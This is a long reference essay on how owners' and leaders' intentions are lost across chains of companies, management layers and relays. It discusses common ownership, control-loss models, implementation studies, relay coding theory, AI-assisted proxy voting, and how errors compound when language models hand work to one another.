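Antón, Ederer, Giné and Schmalz (2023), in *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives*, propose a mechanism that requires much less of the owners. Shareholders who own only one company in an industry want its executives' pay to rise steeply with its profit, so that they cut costs and compete for customers. Shareholders who own the whole industry gain less from that competition and may never push for such pay. The executives then work less hard at cutting costs, and prices stay higher, without anyone at the company considering its rivals' shareholders.

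The study compared American companies over time, and also compared changes in executive pay where common ownership rose with changes where it didn't. Executives' wealth depended less on company performance where common ownership was higher. This is better evidence than the airline fares of how common owners could influence decisions inside a company, because shareholders vote on executive pay. The claim that weaker pay incentives lead to higher prices still rests mainly on the study's model.

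*Characteristics Design* (2026) models companies that choose the features of their products as well as how much to produce. Two rivals with the same owners might compete less by making their products less alike instead of cutting output, and some customers may prefer having the choice. In that model, common ownership could raise or lower overall output and welfare.

### Texas v. BlackRock

A group of American states, led by the Texas attorney general, has sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. The suit alleges that the three firms used their combined shareholdings in coal companies to hold down production, which raised energy prices, and that they used environmental goals as a pretext. The federal Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission filed a statement supporting the case.

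Vanguard settled on 26 February 2026 without the other two. According to Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit* (2026), it agreed to pay $29.5 million, to cooperate with the states, and not to direct companies' strategies, threaten to sell its shares to influence them, or nominate directors. It also agreed to let investors choose a voting policy in funds that together hold at least half the assets of the American share funds it advises. The Texas Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Paxton Secures Historic, Industry-Changing Agreement with Vanguard*, said this would let customers make their views known. So far, few of the investors who can choose a voting policy have done so.

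BlackRock and State Street kept contesting the suit. In May 2026 they argued that the chain from their investments to household electricity prices "stretches through multiple intervening markets and countless nonparties", as Perera (2026) reported in *BlackRock, State Street Push To Trim Red State AGs' Suit*. By early November the judge had narrowed the case but let Iowa and Nebraska continue with claims on behalf of residents who buy electricity, according to Jarvis (2026) in *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*. The ruling did not decide whether those claims are true.

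The Texas attorney general's office, which is leading the suit, will also soon have a new head. Law360's *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG* reports that Johnson beat his Republican opponent in November 2026. The states that brought the suit all had Republican attorneys general, so his office may take a different view of the case.

The states allege that the managers pressed coal companies to produce less. Under the profit-weight theory, companies might produce less even if the managers did nothing, so a verdict for either side would not settle whether the theory is correct. Vanguard's promises rule out giving orders, but they don't remove this possibility, because Vanguard still owns shares in the competing companies and their executives know it.

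Backus and his co-authors calculate that if companies had disregarded BlackRock and Vanguard altogether in 2017, the average profit weight would have been about 0.46 instead of 0.7. It would still have been about two-thirds as large because so many other investors also own the whole market.

### What a chain-by-chain account misses

The formula shows a gap in tracing influence one chain at a time, even if companies don't follow it closely. The table below applies proportional control to Avon's fare cut. In every row, somebody holds 10% of Avon and somebody holds 10% of Brent.

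| Who holds the two 10% stakes | Rosa's stake in Avon | Avon's weight on Brent | Value Avon places on the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two unconnected funds | 20% | 0 | £10 million |
| Two unconnected funds | None | 0 | £10 million |
| One fund | 20% | 0.2 | £7.6 million |
| One fund | None | 1 | –£2 million |

An account that follows each chain separately would record the same two 10% stakes in every row, so it couldn't explain why passengers get cheaper fares in the first three rows but not in the last. Part of the influence over an industry comes from holding stakes in competing companies together, so adding up the influence over each company misses it. An account of an industry needs to record, for each pair of competitors, which investors hold both and how large the other shareholders' stakes are.

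The fund's holdings outside the airline industry also matter. If businesses in which it holds 10% would save £3 million on flights, the fund gains £300,000 from them. This outweighs its £200,000 loss on the airlines, so it should want the fare cut after all. *Cross-Border Ownership and Input Access* (2026) applies profit weights to suppliers as well as rivals in the lithium industry. In one example, two partners each own half of a refinery. One also owns all of a mine that supplies it, and the other owns all of a competing refinery. The shared refinery gives full weight to the profits of both the mine and the competitor, while the mine and the competitor each give the shared refinery's profits a weight of only one half. The paper treats proportional control as an approximation, and with so many interests to combine, errors in the control weights could easily change the sign of the result.

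It is also unclear whose influence this is. Suppose the fund that holds both airlines is the nurse's pension fund. The fare cut would cost the fund £200,000, and her share of that is 40p, so she wants the cut if it would save her £30 on a flight. An airline that keeps fares up for its shareholders is responding to her fund's holdings rather than her wishes, so she has no influence over the fare under the definition used here. The asset manager has little reason to care about the loss either, since its fee on £200,000 is only about £80 a year. If common ownership does keep fares up, much of the effect may belong in the unattributed remainder, because it can arise without anyone having wanted it.

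Companies can also be linked in ways that shareholder registers don't record. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) studies grid batteries whose owners hire outside providers to bid for them in electricity markets. Joint profit maximization among batteries that shared a provider explained their bids significantly better than each owner maximizing profit from only its own batteries. Batteries with a different owner accounted for 83% of the effect on other batteries that was factored into the bids. The same test found no such pattern in a neighbouring market that pays batteries to keep the grid's frequency stable. Tracing the batteries' ownership would have shown separate companies competing with each other.

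## How losses of control combine across layers

The founder who owns 60% of H, which owns 55% of S, which owns 51% of T, has the votes to choose every board in her chain. Suppose she tells H's directors that T should keep its smallest call centre open. They ask S's directors to avoid closures where practical, S's directors mention this to T's board along with a dozen other priorities, and T's managers close the site. Nobody outvoted her, but her request weakened as each board passed it on, and no calculation with her shares would have revealed this.

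The retention rate, the fraction of a layer's decisions that come out as the layer above intended, measures this kind of loss. If a chain has five layers with a rate of 90% each, multiplying the rates gives 59% for the whole chain, while taking the weakest link gives 90%. People apply the same two rules to ownership shares, but here the choice between them depends on a fact, whether the layers tend to fail on the same decisions.

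### Williamson's model of the firm

Economists came to this problem by asking why firms don't grow for ever. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that every extra level of management costs the people at the top some of their control. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. If that fraction is *a* at every level and the firm has *n* levels, the fraction that survives from top to bottom is:

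A = aⁿ⁻¹

The exponent is *n* − 1 because instructions in a firm with three levels change hands only twice.

Williamson took the idea partly from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings from one person to the next. In one case, 18 people each copied the previous person's drawing, and an owl turned into a recognizable cat. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes Williamson's account at length. Williamson thought that instructions get distorted on the way down and information on the way up, even when everyone wants the same thing. The loss is greater when subordinates have aims of their own.

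To see what this does to the size of a firm, suppose each manager supervises *s* people. An extra level multiplies the number of production workers by *s*, but multiplies output by only *as*. Let P be the value of what a worker produces when all of her work serves the top's intentions, w₀ her wage, and β the ratio of pay at one level to pay at the level below. The firm's profit is:

P(as)ⁿ⁻¹ − w₀ Σᵢ sⁱ⁻¹βⁿ⁻ⁱ

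Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, gives the number of levels that makes this as large as possible:

n* = 1 + (1/log a) × [log(w₀/P) + log(s/(s − β)) + log(log s/log(as))]

This number is finite whenever *a* is below 1, but it can still be very large. The table assumes that a worker produces four times her wage, that each manager supervises five people, and that pay rises by half at each level.

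| Control at each level | Best number of levels | Production workers | Intentions that reach the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3 | 25 | 49% |
| 80% | 5 | 625 | 41% |
| 90% | 10 | About 2 million | 39% |

A small improvement in control at each level allows a far larger firm. The last column shows that in every row, the most profitable firm loses more than half of the owner's intentions before they reach the shop floor. She earns more from a large firm that follows her intentions loosely than from a small one that follows them closely. Heavy losses of control in a big company therefore don't show that anyone has made a mistake.

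The model treats lost control as lost output. If a worker spends a fifth of her time on things the owner didn't want, that time produces nothing in the model. In reality it usually serves someone else's purpose, such as a manager's wish for a larger department, and tracing influence requires finding out whose. The model also takes *a* as given, and Mookherjee points out that it doesn't explain where the losses come from.

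### When the loss depends on supervision

In 1978, Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz tried to explain the losses with a model that Mookherjee describes in detail. Each employee chooses what fraction of the week to work. A supervisor divides her time equally among her subordinates, and the more time she has for each, the more likely she is to find out how much they worked. If she finds that someone worked 70% of the week, that person gets 70% of the wage, while anyone she doesn't check gets the full wage. Supervisors are employees too, so the level above checks and pays them in the same way.

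Suppose the owner can run a profitable firm as its only supervisor, and earns more from it than she would by doing the production work alone. She can copy the arrangement at every level, with the same wages and the same number of subordinates for each supervisor. A supervisor who has the same pay and the same chance of being checked as a production worker will work just as hard. If everybody works 80% of the week in a firm with two levels, they will do the same in a firm with twenty. Profit grows without limit as the owner adds levels.

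The losses don't multiply in this model because a supervisor's idleness only makes checks on the people directly below her less frequent, and the arrangement already allows for that. No message has to pass intact from the owner to the shop floor.

The result holds only if employees can't predict when someone will be watching them. If they can, they work only during those hours. Getting 100 people to work for half the week then takes 100 half-weeks, or 50 weeks, of supervision. The supervisors need as much supervision themselves, and so on up to the owner, who would have to supply 50 weeks of her own time every week. Since she can't, the size of the firm is limited after all.

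Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject the idea of unlimited size and cite a 1981 article that they say refuted it mathematically. Mookherjee, reviewing the field in 2009, treats the result as sound and reports that it also holds in later models where nobody can observe a supervisor's effort directly. He seems right about the logic, since the argument for copying the arrangement is short and easy to follow. But Calvo and Wellisz modelled effort, while Williamson was mostly concerned with understanding. A surprise check can establish that a manager was at her desk, but it is less useful for finding out whether she understood what the founder meant by keeping a call centre open.

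Qian (1994), in *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, combined the two approaches. In his model, the firm's revenue depends on the product of effort at every level, so a lazy manager reduces output directly as well as through her subordinates. If nobody can work at full effort, the product shrinks towards zero as levels are added, and the firm again has a limited size. Mookherjee objects that the model gives no reason why a supervisor's effort should matter beyond its effect on the people she supervises. This criticism is fair, and it means that Qian, like Williamson, assumed the multiplication rather than deriving it.

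Qian also found that in the best hierarchy, effort falls from each level to the next. Applying the retention rate measured among the directors at the top to every layer could therefore overestimate how much reaches the bottom.

Rates may also change over time. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn simulated one superior and one completely honest subordinate. The superior needs information to give good orders and has to ask the subordinate for most of it. When her understanding of the situation gets worse, she asks worse questions, receives worse answers, and gives worse orders. In eight of ten runs of 100 decisions, control collapsed suddenly and permanently, at unpredictable times. Control also collapsed in the other two when they ran longer.

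Their conclusion that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable goes well beyond what the simulation can support. In an earlier version, the quality of the answers was proportional to the quality of the questions, and control did not collapse. The collapse appeared only after they raised the quality of the questions to the power of 1.2, on the grounds that people distort information more when it makes less sense to them. That is plausible, but they chose the exponent, and it determines whether control collapses. The simulation is more useful as a warning that a layer with a rate of 90% today may not keep it.

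### Seventy agreements in Oakland

Political scientists know the multiplication argument from *Implementation* (Pressman and Wildavsky, 1984; first published in 1973), a study of a federal programme to create jobs in Oakland, California. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 separate agreements that the programme needed from the offices and groups involved. Even if each agreement was 99% likely, the chance of getting all 70 was 0.99^70, or about 49%. At 95% each, it would have been less than 3%.

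Some federal programmes do work, so either officials almost always agree or the calculation is wrong. In 1982 Elinor Bowen argued that the calculation treats the agreements as independent and allows only one attempt at each.

A programme's supporters can go back to an office that has refused. If each agreement has a 99% chance and the supporters may ask twice, each becomes 99.99% likely and the chance of getting all 70 rises from 49% to 99.3%. Persistence helps even when the individual chances are much worse. Here each request has an 80% chance:

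| Attempts allowed | Chance of each agreement | Chance of all 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.00002% |
| 2 | 96% | 6% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 57% |
| 4 | 99.84% | 89% |

These figures assume that the second request is as likely to succeed as the first. An office that refused because it was busy may well agree next time, but one that refused on principle probably won't.

One agreement can also affect the chance of another. Officials can bargain over several at once, and an office may join a programme because others already have. If the 70 agreements came in ten packages of seven, and each package had a 99% chance of being agreed, the whole programme would have about a 90% chance.

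Supporters can also drop the parts of the programme that people object to. This makes approval more likely, but the approved programme is no longer what they set out to do. A programme could win all 70 agreements this way and keep very little of the original intention, so the number of agreements is a poor measure of how much of that intention remains.

In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) tested the original model and found that its conclusion depended on its assumptions and computations. He also found no empirical basis for the probabilities, since nobody had observed that 99% or 80% of such requests succeed. In *The thesis of incongruent implementation*, Hupe (2011) writes that the pessimistic view was still common among policy makers almost thirty years after Bowen's critique, although researchers had hardly investigated it further. The 49% is therefore best treated as an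 illustration of how fast small losses can multiply, not as an estimate of how often governments fail.

### How much five layers can lose

The product may be wrong if the layers do not fail independently. If 100 decisions pass down through five layers and each layer spoils 10 of them, the number that survive depends on how much the spoiled sets overlap. About 59 survive if each layer spoils a random tenth regardless of what the others do, as the product assumes. Only 50 survive if every layer spoils a different 10, and 90 survive if all five spoil the same 10.

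The same reasoning works for any set of retention rates r₁, r₂ and so on, as long as a spoiled decision stays spoiled. The joint rate R, the share of decisions that reach the bottom as the top intended, must satisfy:

max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − rᵢ)) ≤ R ≤ min rᵢ

The lower limit holds because the number of spoiled decisions can't exceed the sum of all the layers' failures. The upper limit holds because the decisions the worst layer spoils are lost even if the other layers are perfect. The weakest-link rule therefore gives the most control a chain can keep, and a chain keeps that much only when the other layers fail only on decisions that the worst layer also spoils.

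| Layers | Failures never overlap | Failures are independent | Failures overlap completely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at 90% | 80% | 81% | 90% |
| Five at 90% | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| Ten at 90% | 0% | 35% | 90% |
| One each at 99%, 95% and 60% | 54% | 56% | 60% |
| Seventy at 99% | 30% | 49% | 99% |

When one layer is much worse than the others, as in the fourth row, the rules give nearly the same result, so the choice between them hardly matters. It matters most in long chains of similar layers. Pressman and Wildavsky's 49%, for example, lies in a range from 30% to 99%, and even that range assumes that the 99% chance of success at each step is correct and that nobody asks again after a refusal.

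Failures at different layers of a company probably often overlap, because an instruction that is expensive or unpopular at one level tends to be so at the next. Layers with different specialities may instead fail on different instructions, for example if the finance department blocks spending while the lawyers block risky contracts. Little of the research on hierarchies tries to measure which pattern is more common.

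We can also multiply the layers' success rates without assuming independence if we measure each layer only on the decisions that reached it intact. In van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn's example, 90% of the top manager's instructions reach a middle manager correctly, and she passes on 95% of those correctly to the workers. The workers therefore receive exactly 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, of the instructions correctly, whether or not the two kinds of failure are related. If five layers each spoil a different 10 decisions out of 100, the rates measured this way are 90/100, 80/90, 70/80, 60/70 and 50/60, which multiply to exactly 50%.

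An average retention rate can also make control look good when most of the decisions that matter are lost. Suppose 80 of the 100 decisions are routine and always go through, while the other 20 are contentious and each layer spoils half of those that reach it. The first layer retains 90 of the 100. If the later layers treat contentious decisions the same way, about 81 decisions survive all five layers, including all 80 routine ones but fewer than one of the 20 contentious ones. A useful retention rate therefore covers only decisions on which the layer would otherwise have acted differently.

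### Messages passing through relays

Engineers have a more developed theory of the same problem for messages relayed along a chain of unreliable links. A link's capacity is the highest rate at which it can carry information with a negligible chance of error. No chain can carry information faster than its lowest-capacity link, because a relay can't recover information that never reached it.

Whether a line can reach that ceiling depends on what the relays do. Suppose a line has five links and each loses 10% of the packets sent over it. If every relay simply forwards whatever arrives, only 59% of the packets reach the end. Pakzad, Fragouli and Shokrollahi, in *Coding Schemes for Line Networks*, study a better method for links of this kind:

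1. The sender adds redundancy to the message, so that a receiver can reconstruct all of it from any sufficiently large part.
2. The first relay collects enough packets to work out the whole message.
3. It then encodes the message afresh and sends it over the next link with full redundancy.
4. Every later relay does the same.

If each relay decodes the message and restates it, losses on one link no longer add to losses on the next, and the line can carry information at close to 90% of its lossless rate. This matches the weakest-link figure for five layers that each retain 90% of control. If the relays only forward the message, the losses compound and the rate falls to about 59%, which matches the product of the five retention rates.

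Restating a message takes time and memory. Pakzad and colleagues calculate that a relay that decodes everything must store the whole message and adds a delay proportional to the message's length. If relays can confirm what they have received, the delay and the memory grow only with the square root of the length.

Plain forwarding does even worse when links are noisier and a yes can arrive as a no. If each of five links reverses 10% of the answers, a single link has a capacity of 0.53 bits per use, while all five with plain forwarding have 0.08. A yes-or-no instruction still arrives correctly 66% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This is higher than the 59% chance that no link reverses the instruction, because two reversals cancel out. Influence is better measured by how much more likely a yes is to arrive when the top wants a yes than when it wants a no. This difference is 80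 percentage points after one link and 33 after five, because it multiplies exactly across links (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

For a line to keep a steady rate as it gets longer, its relays' blocks and memory need to grow only with the logarithm of the number of links, so doubling the line's length adds just a fixed amount at each relay. With unlimited memory at the relays, a line's capacity is known to equal that of its lowest-capacity link. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Capacity Scalability of Line Networks with Batched Codes*, study relays limited to short blocks of fixed length. They find that the achievable rate falls exponentially as the line gets longer, unless the links can send some messages with no possibility of error. *Information Theory of Molecular Communication* (2016) reports a similar earlier finding and concludes that relays of limited complexity are not helpful.

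A short message is much easier to protect. *On the Information Velocity over a Tandem of Erasure Channels* (2026) describes a scheme in which the sender keeps repeating one yes-or-no answer and each relay keeps repeating the last answer it received. The chance of error falls towards zero as the line gets longer, provided the receiver waits slightly longer than the average time an answer takes to arrive. With 70 links that each lose 10% of transmissions, that average is about 78 steps, compared with 70 on a perfect line. Repeating requests in Oakland would have worked in much the same way, though officials take longer to answer.

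Passing on less detail can also help in longer chains. *Improved Capacity Approximations for Gaussian Relay Networks* (2013) considers relays that round off a signal and send it on without decoding it. It shows that if relays round more coarsely as the chain gets longer, the shortfall from the upper bound on the transmission rate grows with the logarithm of the number of relays instead of in direct proportion to it.

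The comparison with companies is imperfect because relays have no aims of their own and use a code fixed in advance. Capacity also describes long streams of information, whereas the founder may need a single unusual decision carried out. Still, the theory shows that a long chain doesn't have to lose a lot just because each step loses a little. A director who knows why the founder wants the call centre open can restate her wish in terms T's managers will understand. If he just forwards her email, he passes on its ambiguities and adds his own.

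### Chains that do better than their worst layer

The ceiling assumes that spoiled decisions are never corrected and that every decision passes through every layer. If either assumption fails, a chain can retain more control than its worst layer does.

Suppose the 100 decisions pass through five independent layers that retain 90% each, and an auditor then reverses nine-tenths of the 41 failures. About 96 decisions now match the founder's intentions. An auditor can reconstruct those intentions from a copy of the founder's original letter, and so can a manager who notices that an order contradicts everything else she knows about the company. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn deny that monitoring could do this, arguing that a copy can't be more faithful than its original. They are right about an auditor who sees only the garbled instruction.

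An auditor helps only if she fails on different decisions from the people she checks. Mookherjee describes a 1986 model by the economist Jean Tirole in which a worker bribes a supervisor to suppress evidence of how productive the worker could be. The supervisor then fails exactly when the worker has something to hide, which makes the check worthless. Overlapping failures do help in a chain where every layer has to pass decisions on, because fewer decisions are spoiled in total.

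The founder can also bypass a layer by telephoning T's managers herself. *Wireless Network Information Flow* (2009) analyses a sender who can reach a receiver both directly and through one relay. In its simplified model, the most information that can get through is the capacity of the direct link or of the relay route's weaker link, whichever is greater. A company may do better than its better route on a single decision if either message is enough. Suppose the chain gets the founder's wish through 59% of the time and her telephone call works 80% of the time. At least one succeeds 92% of the time if the two fail independently, but only 80% of the time if the call works whenever the chain does.

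Many unreliable routes can together form a reliable one. *The Binary-Symmetric Parallel-Relay Network* (2010) calculates that 387 parallel relays, each with an error rate of 40%, can carry 0.9999 bits per use, out of a maximum of 1. This requires their errors to be independent, so 387 managers who all misread the same memo would relay it no better than one.

Majority voting inside a layer can have a similar effect. If three directors each independently follow the founder's wishes 90% of the time, a majority does so 97% of the time. Voting reduces her control if each director follows her wishes less than half the time. At 40% each, a majority follows her wishes only 35% of the time.

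Vote shares don't belong in these formulas. A holder with 51% of the votes wins every ordinary vote, so treating her 51% as a retention rate would record a loss of control that never happened. She can still lose the directors' obedience after she appoints them, but this needs separate evidence.

### Choosing between multiplying and capping

The following procedure is this reference's own synthesis, not an established method.

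1. **Separate income, votes and intentions.** For income, multiply the stakes. For votes, check who can win at each link. The remaining steps concern intentions.
2. **Pick decisions on which the top and the layers below would have chosen differently.** Agreement on anything else says little about influence.
3. **Compare the two ends of the chain if possible.** Records of what the top wanted and what the bottom did give the joint rate directly, and no rule is necessary.
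4. **Otherwise, measure each layer on the decisions that reached it intact, and multiply.** The result is exact if no later layer repairs a failure and no decision goes round a layer.
5. **If only overall rates are available, report the range.** Use the product as a single estimate only where there is some reason to think failures are independent. Move towards the weakest link where the same decisions fail at every layer, and towards the lower limit where layers fail on different ones.
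6. **Look for repairs and direct routes.** Where they exist, the weakest link is no longer a ceiling, and an estimate has to include them separately.

In the founder's case, suppose that on contested questions H's directors retain 95% of what comes from above, S's directors 90%, T's directors 90% and T's managers 80%. If these are overall rates, between 55% and 80% of her intentions reach the call centres, or about 62% if the failures are independent. Suppose interviews then show that directors and managers both resist closing or keeping sites on anyone's orders but carry out most of her other instructions. Because they resist the same instructions, her joint rate is probably nearer to 80%, but her influence over whether a particular call centre stays open may be close to zero.

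## What changes when a layer is automated

Replacing a layer's people with software can raise or lower its retention rate, even if someone still formally approves each decision. It can also change which decisions go wrong and whether anyone notices. Some asset managers are already automating part of the layer that votes other people's shares.

### Software in shareholder voting

In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset management arm announced that it would stop using proxy advisers, the firms that sell voting recommendations, for American companies. It is replacing them with Proxy IQ, an in-house AI tool that collects and analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings, according to Banking Dive. JPMorgan planned to complete the switch by the end of March. Proxy IQ runs on an investment platform that held more than $3 trillion at the end of 2024.

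People at JPMorgan still decide how to vote, but sources differ on which people. Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues (2026), in *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape*, report that the tool will manage the voting process and give recommendations to portfolio managers, who choose which shares to hold. According to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Will Curbs on Proxy Advisors Make Shareholder Votes Less Predictable?* (2026), the in-house stewardship team, which handles relations with companies, makes the decision. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Global Proxy Voting Guidelines* assign roles to both groups and to committees that can escalate errors. The stewardship team has more than 30 specialists, according to the firm's *Investment Stewardship Report*.

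How much these people really decide depends on how often they depart from the tool's recommendations, and the published extracts from JPMorgan's memo don't include that number.

Wells Fargo's wealth management business made a similar announcement on 28 January, but its change involves less AI, judging by its own description. Wells Fargo (2026) said that it would direct votes under its own policy and instructions, with administrative support from the technology company Broadridge. Software that delivers a vote someone has already chosen is a much smaller change than software that recommends one. Romanek points out in *Second Institutional Investor Stops Using Proxy Advisors* that the new system also doesn't cover Wells Fargo's mutual funds, whose shares a separate company votes.

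Both changes move influence from the proxy advisers to the managers, and savers have no more say than before. The changes may also bring back conflicts of interest. Daly recalls that the American securities regulator once indicated, in letters it has since withdrawn, that managers could avoid these conflicts by outsourcing their votes. A bank has such a conflict when it sells services to a company and also votes its clients' shares in that company, and an in-house tool applies whatever policy the bank gives it.

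Some new entrants go further than JPMorgan and offer voting services that the proxy adviser Glass Lewis, quoted by Mondaq, describes as "completely AI-driven". Glass Lewis calls these services unproven and expects analysts and AI to share the work. It has an interest in that outcome because it employs analysts, but it is also spending more on AI.

### How automation could raise retention

Goodwin (2026) writes in *AI and the Future of Proxy Research* that a large investor may vote at 6,000 or more meetings in a season, and that research on difficult votes often arrives too late for anyone to read. He co-founded Tumelo, which sells an AI tool for this work. In those cases the human layer adds little judgment of its own, and software that applies the manager's policy to every meeting could follow it more closely than a tired team copying someone else's recommendation.

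Tumelo's tool works roughly like this:

1. The manager writes its voting rules in plain language.
2. The tool collects each company's filings, usually within an hour of publication.
3. It finds the passages relevant to a rule and answers questions using only those passages, with citations.
4. It produces "For", "Against" or "Refer", and the last of these sends the item to a person.

A rule such as voting against any pay rise above a set size suits automation, because anyone can check the result. Goodwin thinks software should not decide whether a proposal is "material to the company", because that takes judgement and different models give different answers. For such questions, the tool only gathers the evidence.

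When software casts the votes, managers can run a new rule on past meetings before adopting it. They can also measure influence more easily than among people. Checking whether a human team follows the trustees' policy requires knowing how it would have voted under a different one. With software, managers can submit the same filing with the opposite policy and see whether the vote changes.

Automation might also make it practical to consult savers. Interviewing the half million members of the nurse's pension fund for ten minutes each would take about 83,000 hours, or nearly fifty years of one person's working time. Software could hold all the conversations in a week. The bus driver, whose index fund lets her choose among a few voting policies, could instead say that she opposes closing a particular depot, and the software could look for votes that bear on it.

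This is possible, but none of these firms has done it. People would still have to respond, and only about 2% of eligible investors have chosen a policy from Vanguard's menu. Whoever wrote the interview questions would also gain influence over the answers.

### How automation could lower retention

Software that casts votes can misread the documents it relies on. Goodwin reports that general-purpose language models, the systems behind chatbots, answer questions about companies' voting documents correctly about 84% of the time, while Tumelo's tool scores 99.2%. If a vote depends on five such answers and the errors are independent, all five would be right 42% of the time at the lower rate and 96% at the higher one.

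Both accuracy figures come from the vendor, whose staff labelled the test questions, so they need independent confirmation. They also measure only whether the tool read a filing correctly, and a tool can do that and still vote against the client's wishes. Even a tool that passes its tests needs regular retesting, because the underlying models change.

Companies can also adapt to the software. The article on the Harvard forum advises boards to consider how AI models could read their disclosures when writing them. Clearer explanations would help everyone, but a board that learned which phrases moved a voting tool from "Against" to "For" would have gained influence over a layer that is supposed to oversee it.

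A person who approves each vote may not catch any of this. If 30 specialists share 6,000 meetings with ten items each over 60 working days, each specialist has about 14 minutes per item. That may be enough to read a recommendation, but not to repeat the research behind it. Because the tool can produce answers within minutes, a manager might also be tempted to cut the team, leaving even less time for each item.

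The reviewer's habits also matter. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux says he writes down his own ideas before asking a model anything because he worries he would otherwise accept whatever it gave him. A voting specialist who sees the recommendation before forming a view has the same problem, and less time to question what it says.

### Passing work from one model to the next

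When several layers in a row are automated, one model's output becomes the next model's input. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (April 2026), Laban, Schnabel and Neville measured how much of a document survives this. They gave 19 language models documents from 52 kinds of work, such as accounts, recipes and computer code, and asked for a series of reversible edits. For example, a model had to split a charity's ledger into files by type of expense, then merge them back into one in date order. If it made no mistakes, the final ledger would match the original.

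Each relay had ten such pairs, or 20 edits. The model made each edit in a fresh session, with no memory of the earlier ones. A program written for each kind of document then scored how closely the result matched the original in content, ignoring harmless changes such as writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g.

The table's fourth column shows what the product rule would predict if every later pair of edits lost the same fraction as the first pair. The last column shows the constant loss per edit that would produce the observed final score.

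| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Product-rule prediction for 20 edits | Loss per edit over all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 72% | 1.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 55% | 1.6% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 64.1% | 39% | 2.2% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 0.04% | 9.1% |

The losses are large, but smaller than the product rule predicts. One likely reason is that some documents are much harder than others, so the failures concentrate in certain relays. In 13.9% of GPT 5.4's relays, the score fell by at least 10 points during the first pair of edits. If every relay had faced that risk at each pair, 78% would have had such a failure by the end, but only 55% did.

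These big failures accounted for about 80% of the total damage. Between them, a model could complete several edits almost perfectly, so a manager who checked a few early results might reasonably conclude that the work was safe to leave unsupervised. The best models' errors are also harder to spot, because they mostly left items in place but got them wrong, while weaker models mostly deleted things.

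When Laban and colleagues extended the relays to 100 edits, GPT 5.4's score fell to 58.7%, although the decline slowed. Giving four of the models basic tools for reading files and running code lowered their final scores by 6 points on average. Removing irrelevant documents from GPT 5.4's input raised its final score from 71.5% to 77.8%.

The experiment is a harsh test in one respect, because nobody could go back to the original document to repair a mistake, as people in most offices could. Losses also depended heavily on the type of work, and 17 of the 19 models finished with practically none in the programming language Python. The measured losses will soon be out of date, since 16 months separate GPT 4o from GPT 5.4. A layer that applies fixed rules to structured records may soon lose very little, if it loses anything now, but rewriting a board's loosely worded wishes is closer to the work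 on documents that the models did badly.

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that shows how meaning can drift. Two small models translated short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One text reported that a lorry driver had been fined after his load of slabs wrecked a passing car. In one chain through Thai, it became a story about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a rock caused an explosion.

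The intermediate language made a big difference. On news articles, Llama lost an average of 0.004 in factual accuracy per round through French and 0.018 through Thai, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other model, Mistral, lost 0.007 and 0.038. These averages can't hold for all 100 rounds, because losing 0.038 each time would use up the whole scale in about 26 rounds. They are more useful for comparing chains than for predicting a chain's final accuracy. Tighter instructions and less randomness in the models' output reduced the drift but did not stop it.

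### When models make the same mistakes

How much an automated chain loses depends partly on whether its models fail on the same decisions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed randomly among the three wrong answers. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

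Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. Buying a second model from a different supplier is therefore less of a safeguard than it seems. However, the study's 60% figure is how often two models agreed when both were wrong, not the share of one model's failures that another would repeat.

Among models, as among people, shared mistakes reduce the damage when decisions simply pass from layer to layer, but make it harder for one layer to catch another's mistakes.

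Suppose two automated layers each spoil 10 of every 100 decisions. A checker then compares each result with the original instruction. It never spoils a good decision, and it reverses every failure except on the 10 decisions that it would get wrong itself.

| How the two layers fail | No checker | Checker fails independently | Checker fails on the same decisions as the first layer |
|---|---|---|---|
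| Independently | 81 survive | 98 survive | 90 survive |
| On the same decisions | 90 survive | 99 survive | 90 survive |

Without a checker, using the same model twice saves nine decisions. A checker that also uses that model adds nothing, and the result is worse than three layers that fail independently. The best arrangement uses similar models to pass decisions along and something quite different to check them.

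The translation experiment weakly supports the first half of that advice, since it suggests that variety among the layers that pass a message on isn't useful for its own sake. When Mohamed and colleagues mixed their two models in one chain, the French results were slightly worse than with either model alone, and the Thai results fell between those of the two models.

The second half is harder to follow if good models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested this by having some models mark the answers of others. The markers consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. They also underrated more accurate models. Measuring an automated layer's retention rate by having another model judge its decisions could therefore give too high a figure.

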